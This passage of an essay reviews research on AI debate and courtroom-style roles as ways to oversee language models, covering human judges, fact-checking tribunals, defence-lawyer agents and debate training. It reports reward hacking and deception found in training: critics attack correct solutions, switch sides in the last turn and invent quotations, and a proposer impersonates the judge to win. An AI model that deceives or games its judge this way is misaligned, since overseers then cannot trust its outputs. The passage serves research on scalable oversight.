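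The guided group chose the right answer 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without research. After research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. But failing to find a contradiction in an unfamiliar field is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially with poor guidance. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer when the model was wrong.

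The main experiment didn't include a debate. In a smaller pilot with an older model, participants who saw one argument for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time. Participants who didn't see the arguments were right 69 per cent of the time, and the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. One speech on each side with no replies is a weak form of debate, and we can't tell from the pilot how a longer one would do.

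These results suggest that the judge of an AI debate shouldn't know which answer the system would normally give. This is easy to arrange when two copies each defend an answer, but impossible when one copy proposes a solution and the other criticises it. Recchia and colleagues also show how a person and a model can do well together without any real oversight. If the model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and a person knows the answers to 20 of them, including five the model gets wrong, the person can accept the model's answer on the rest and they will score 80 together. The person never has to find a flaw in an argument. As the questions became too hard for the person to know any answers, the score would fall back towards the model's own.

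### Taking away the courtroom roles

Some developers give AI models courtroom roles, hoping to get better verdicts. To find out whether the roles matter, researchers have to compare a system that uses them with a similar one that doesn't.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a "Tribunal" to check factual claims against a fixed set of passages:

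1. An advocate proposes findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. A challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications without seeing the advocate's work.
3. Software confirms that the quotations are genuine.
4. An auditor decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side it was meant to support.
5. Software derives a verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if there are none.

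The same small model played every role in the main test. For comparison, the researchers had it judge each claim either once or by majority vote over five runs, each with the passages in a different order.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading by a single judge | 186 |
| Majority of five readings | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 |
| Single judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

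Asking the single judge five times used about as much computation as a Tribunal hearing and produced 32 more correct verdicts. The Tribunal did badly because it abstained on 132 claims. When it did reach a verdict, it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the single judge's definite verdicts. The Tribunal was therefore more useful as a check on the judge than as a replacement, but even as a check it did no better than asking the judge five times.

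Replacing the advocate and challenger with a larger model changed very little, while replacing the auditor changed many more verdicts. The choice of lawyer mattered much more in Philadelphia, but lawyers there could look for evidence and negotiate. In this experiment everyone had the same passages and nobody could search for others, so it did not test the ability to find evidence, which is one of the main reasons for having opposing lawyers.

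*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested a defence lawyer more directly. Models that predict criminal verdicts usually read a summary of the facts written from the prosecution's point of view, and tend to accept that view. In the paper's system, one model acts as both judge and defence lawyer. The judge asks in turn whether there was an offence, whether it was justified and whether the defendant was responsible. At each stage the lawyer argues for the defendant, and the judge reconsiders.

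They then removed the lawyer, or replaced it with a neutral critic that only checked the judge's reasoning. The table applies the error rates from one set of cases to 500 innocent and 500 guilty defendants. The innocent cases in that set were artificial.

| Who responds to the judge | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 116 | 108 | 224 |
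| Nobody | 194 | 10 | 204 |
| Neutral critic | 282 | 10 | 292 |

The role clearly matters, since the neutral critic made things worse and the lawyer protected many innocent defendants. But the lawyer also freed so many guilty defendants that total errors rose. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the threshold for conviction, not as an aid to reasoning. The criminal standard of proof shifts that threshold in the same direction, but there is no reason to favour one side in a debate about whether a program works.

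The lawyer's effect also varied with the model. On real South Korean judgments, adding the lawyer cut the share of innocent defendants convicted from 84 to 17 per cent with a Qwen model, but raised it from 37 to 46 per cent with a Llama model. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to a model that had already learned to recognise artificial innocent cases, the model acquitted nearly every guilty defendant.

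### Training critics to win

A critic that gains from fooling the judge can learn to do so during training. Wells and colleagues, whose MATS project prompted the 2026 exchange between former debaters, trained models on competition mathematics with a method called propose, critique, decide. The critic speaks once in the short version, while in the longer version the proposer replies and the critic speaks last. The critic wins if the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct.

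With a weak judge, the critics learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance by insisting that a correct solution didn't count as a proof. In the longer version they first agreed that the solution looked right, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge also came to reject more of them, but more slowly.

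Policy debate's ban on new arguments in the rebuttals would have stopped the late change of position, as would giving the proposer the last word. Neither rule would have prevented the false criticism, because critics also learned to make it in the short version, where they had only one turn. Judges would still have had to recognise that the criticism was empty.

The proposers' solutions nevertheless became more accurate. With the weak judge, debate did better than consultancy but worse than training that used the answer key. A proposer can still learn from a judge that makes many mistakes. If the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of incorrect ones, it rejects most good work, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one. The training fails if that gap closes, or if some trick is accepted more often than a correct solution.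 These results come from one run of each method, and the team had put more effort into its instructions for debate than into those for consultancy.

### Keeping the judge reliable

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind produced a more encouraging result. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on another model's verdicts. In the debate version, Alice wrote a solution and Bob, a copy of the same model, criticised it. The judge voted eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge assessed Alice's solution without a critic.

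Without Bob, Alice soon learned to hack the judge by inserting text that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
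|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is only two points, though it closes 45 per cent of the gap to training with the answer key. Staying near the peak is more valuable than this gain, because on tasks without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall and so couldn't stop training at the best moment.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticism. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. This resembles spreading, except that Alice had no turn in which to answer and the length itself swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but prevented Bob from fully explaining subtle errors.

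Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same title, compare Bob to "a highly motivated defense attorney". Bob may lie, because developers keep only Alice's first answer. The comparison fits in that Alice, like a prosecutor, has to prove her case, while Bob only has to raise a doubt. But even defence lawyers may not knowingly present false evidence, and the 2018 proposal was meant to make both debaters honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that Bob fell short even of their own standard. He found real mistakes, but he also used capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

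Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. In one set of instructions, the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious errors, but he learned to attack correct solutions anyway because that was how he won. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, she obeyed at first, but learned to solve the problems properly under the same pressure to win.

Rebuttals became useful when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal kept the judge reliable for longer and raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, early tests found no benefit from a rebuttal, and Elasky and colleagues found much the same at the time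 of use. Rebuttals seem to matter most when the judge can't check a claim alone. Software that checks quotations could also stop the invented ones.

### Whether the critic needs training too

Self-play trains the critic as well as the proposer. Kenton and colleagues report that critics that didn't learn during training gave little or no benefit over the judge alone, though they tested this only in preliminary runs.

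The research group Arcadia Alignment found something different with a cheaper substitute for training. For each question it generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each criticism. It then imitated a better-trained proposer by drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one the judge liked best. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance that the best of *n* draws is the one ranked *r* is

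(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

Ten draws from 50 solutions include the judge's favourite about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. The group selected the most damaging criticisms in the same way.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable difference. Replies improved accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

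The group tested only 28 questions in its main experiment, and its selection could find only behaviour the models already showed occasionally. Real training can discover new tricks, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge, which an untrained critic may be unable to counter. That could explain why the two teams disagree, but neither has tested it. If untrained critics are good enough, developers could get much of the benefit without training a model to win arguments.

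Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately with access to the answer key. When they rewarded him for labelling Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it accurately. He improved much more slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.
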